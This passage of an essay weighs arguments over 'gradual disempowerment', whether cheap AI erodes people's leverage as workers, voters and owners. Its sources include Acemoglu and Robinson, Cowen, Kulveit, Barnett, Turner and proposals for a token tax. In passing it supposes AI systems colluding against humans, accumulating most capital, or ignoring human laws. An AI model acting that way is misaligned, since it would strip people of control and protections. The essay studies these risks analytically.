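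- If a revolution is possible in four years out of five, the handouts can average 48. The elite can then keep power by paying.

A constant threat can therefore produce welfare payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this helps explain why Germany, with its well-organized workers' movement, introduced social insurance before it became democratic.

In this account, people don't need to be productive to have political power. An unemployed crowd can overthrow a government as easily as an employed one. If AI put millions of people out of work and changed nothing else, the threat of revolt might even grow, which would give elites more reason to share the gains.

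But AI could also make revolts less likely to succeed. Suppose automated surveillance and security forces reduced the average gain from a revolution from 30 a year to 5. Even if the threat arose only one year in five, the elite could prevent a revolution by paying 25 in that year, and would never have to offer the vote. On this theory, cheap AI threatens ordinary people's political power more when it is used for policing than for customer service.

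The theory is about how people first got the vote, but many people already have it. An established right can outlast the threat that produced it, partly because taking it away might provoke a revolt. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson also consider elites who take power back in a coup. A coup requires soldiers willing to take part, or machines that can replace them.

### Does it take a conspiracy?

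The economist Tyler Cowen, in his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but is far from convinced. He doubts that humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners, because people are already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for very little money.

Cowen's most interesting objection is that a single person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, with or without AI. Yet society hardly ever gangs up on a law-abiding individual, because people don't collude enough. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans either, especially Chinese systems with American ones.

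Cowen's reply is a good argument against a sudden, coordinated attack on people's rights. It works less well for wages, which can fall without any collusion. The claims handler's wage fell further when every insurer had the same AI, although each insurer acted only in its own interest. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about this kind of uncoordinated change. Competition between many owners of AI could also help people by making products cheaper, so the reply is stronger against absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment.

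*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more worrying version of Cowen's doubt about control. It objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct mistakes. If people have less influence than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, they have less to lose to AI, but they are also less able to prevent that loss.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that its author describes as very rough notes, makes a more detailed case against the paper. It argues that even if human work becomes worthless, people will still own companies, land and other capital, and will receive the income from it. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between the systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages.

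The author therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and would presumably act on the answer. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans in a world where AI reliably does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't.

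That is a serious objection to the claim that everyone will lose power, but its author still agrees that states have less reason to look after citizens whose work isn't valuable, and that is most of what matters to workers. It may make little difference to the support agent whether she loses her influence to machines or to a few hundred people who own them.

Competition is the usual reason for thinking that even those few hundred could lose control, but it explains why people would stop making decisions better than why they would stop owning the results. A company whose managers insist on approving every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. The owners of the faster company can still collect the profits while leaving every decision to AI.

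Kulveit answers critics in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, speaking only for himself. When he says people will lose economic power, critics tend to reply that the state will redistribute money. When he says the state may stop listening, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he says culture may change too, they suggest an economic or political solution. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable but thinks together they resemble a shell game, because the same declining need for people weakens all three protections.

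Kulveit's reply has some merit because protections are more likely to fail together if their failures have the same cause. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a one-in-five chance of failing to protect people. The chance that all three fail is one in 125 if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in five if they have the same cause. However, the reply doesn't show that any of these protections will fail, and democratic institutions might depend less on people's work than the economy does.

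Kulveit also rejects the hope that future AI will solve the problem. He argues that the most capable AI systems probably won't represent ordinary people, because powerful companies and governments will have built them. He concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if people don't suddenly lose control of AI first.

### Could votes, shares or taxes replace work?

Votes are the most obvious substitute for leverage at work, since they don't depend on anyone's productivity. Retired people produce little for the market, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against the claim that institutions look after only the people they need. But workers also support pensions because most of them expect to retire one day. If nobody's work were valuable, no large group of taxpayers would have that reason to defend pensions. Votes are also useful only while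 officials count them and the losing side gives up power.

Owning capital could replace wages as a source of income. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argues that people could lose relative power without becoming worse off. He compares humanity with the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. They didn't necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. People could live on their property, as retirees do, and trade with AI systems, whose interests may also matter morally. The law would protect people, as it now protects individuals who could never defend themselves against everyone else.

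Ian Turner replied that AI systems might earn better returns than people and end up owning all the capital. Suppose people own 90 percent of it and AI systems 10 percent, and human wealth grows 3 percent a year while AI systems' wealth grows 6 percent. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 77 years. By then, human wealth would have grown nearly tenfold. People would be much less powerful relative to AI but much richer in absolute terms, as Barnett expects, unless land or energy had become too expensive for them.

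*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people could have AI invest for them, so the gap in returns isn't inevitable. Turner also asks what would make much more powerful AI systems obey human laws. Barnett's comparison with today's legal protections doesn't fully answer that question, because the people the law now protects still have something to offer the rest of society.

Another weakness of the comparison with aristocrats is that they owned a great deal when their decline began, while many workers own almost nothing. The same arithmetic would apply if AI companies' shareholders earned 6 percent and everyone else earned 3 percent. In that case, the majority would lose influence to a small minority.

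Shares also give their owners less leverage than work does. If the support agent stops working, her shop loses her answers, but if she sells her shares, someone else buys them and the company carries on. She can vote at the annual meeting, but a small shareholder's vote rarely changes the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital won't prevent human disempowerment. At the least, small owners would depend on the state to protect their property, so they would still need political power.

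Taxes on AI could spread the gains to people who own nothing. Governments will probably need some new source of revenue if wages become a small part of income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε is an elasticity that determines how much taxable labor income shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of GDP when labor receives 60 percent of income, and less than 10 percent of GDP when labor receives 10 percent.

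Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a *token tax*, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token.) Governments would collect the tax in the country where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would get some of the money, and companies couldn't avoid the tax just by moving their profits abroad.

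A token tax would raise very little from cheap AI. Suppose the agent's wage comes to $2.30 per answer and the government takes 25 percent of it, or about 58 cents. If a chatbot answers for 2.3 cents, a 10 percent token tax raises less than a quarter of a cent. The tax would have to be about 2,500 percent to replace the lost revenue. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, which presumably includes the shop's chatbot.

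When AI is that cheap, most of the gain ends up in higher profits or lower prices, so a government would have to tax profits or people's spending. Irwin and colleagues agree that governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. They would consider taxing AI's own capital only in an extreme future where AI also consumed much of what the economy produced.

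A tax on AI raises money, but it doesn't give citizens the leverage they had as workers. A government that relied on such a tax would need to keep AI companies profitable, just as an oil state needs to keep its wells producing. Citizens would depend on their votes to get any of the money.

Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead favors waiting, because the problem would develop slowly and people will later understand it better and have more capable AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable only if people still have enough influence to act once the problem is obvious. While AI saves little money, governments still depend on workers' taxes, but there isn't much new wealth to claim. If the price of AI then falls quickly, workers may have only a few years in which that wealth exists and governments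 still need them.
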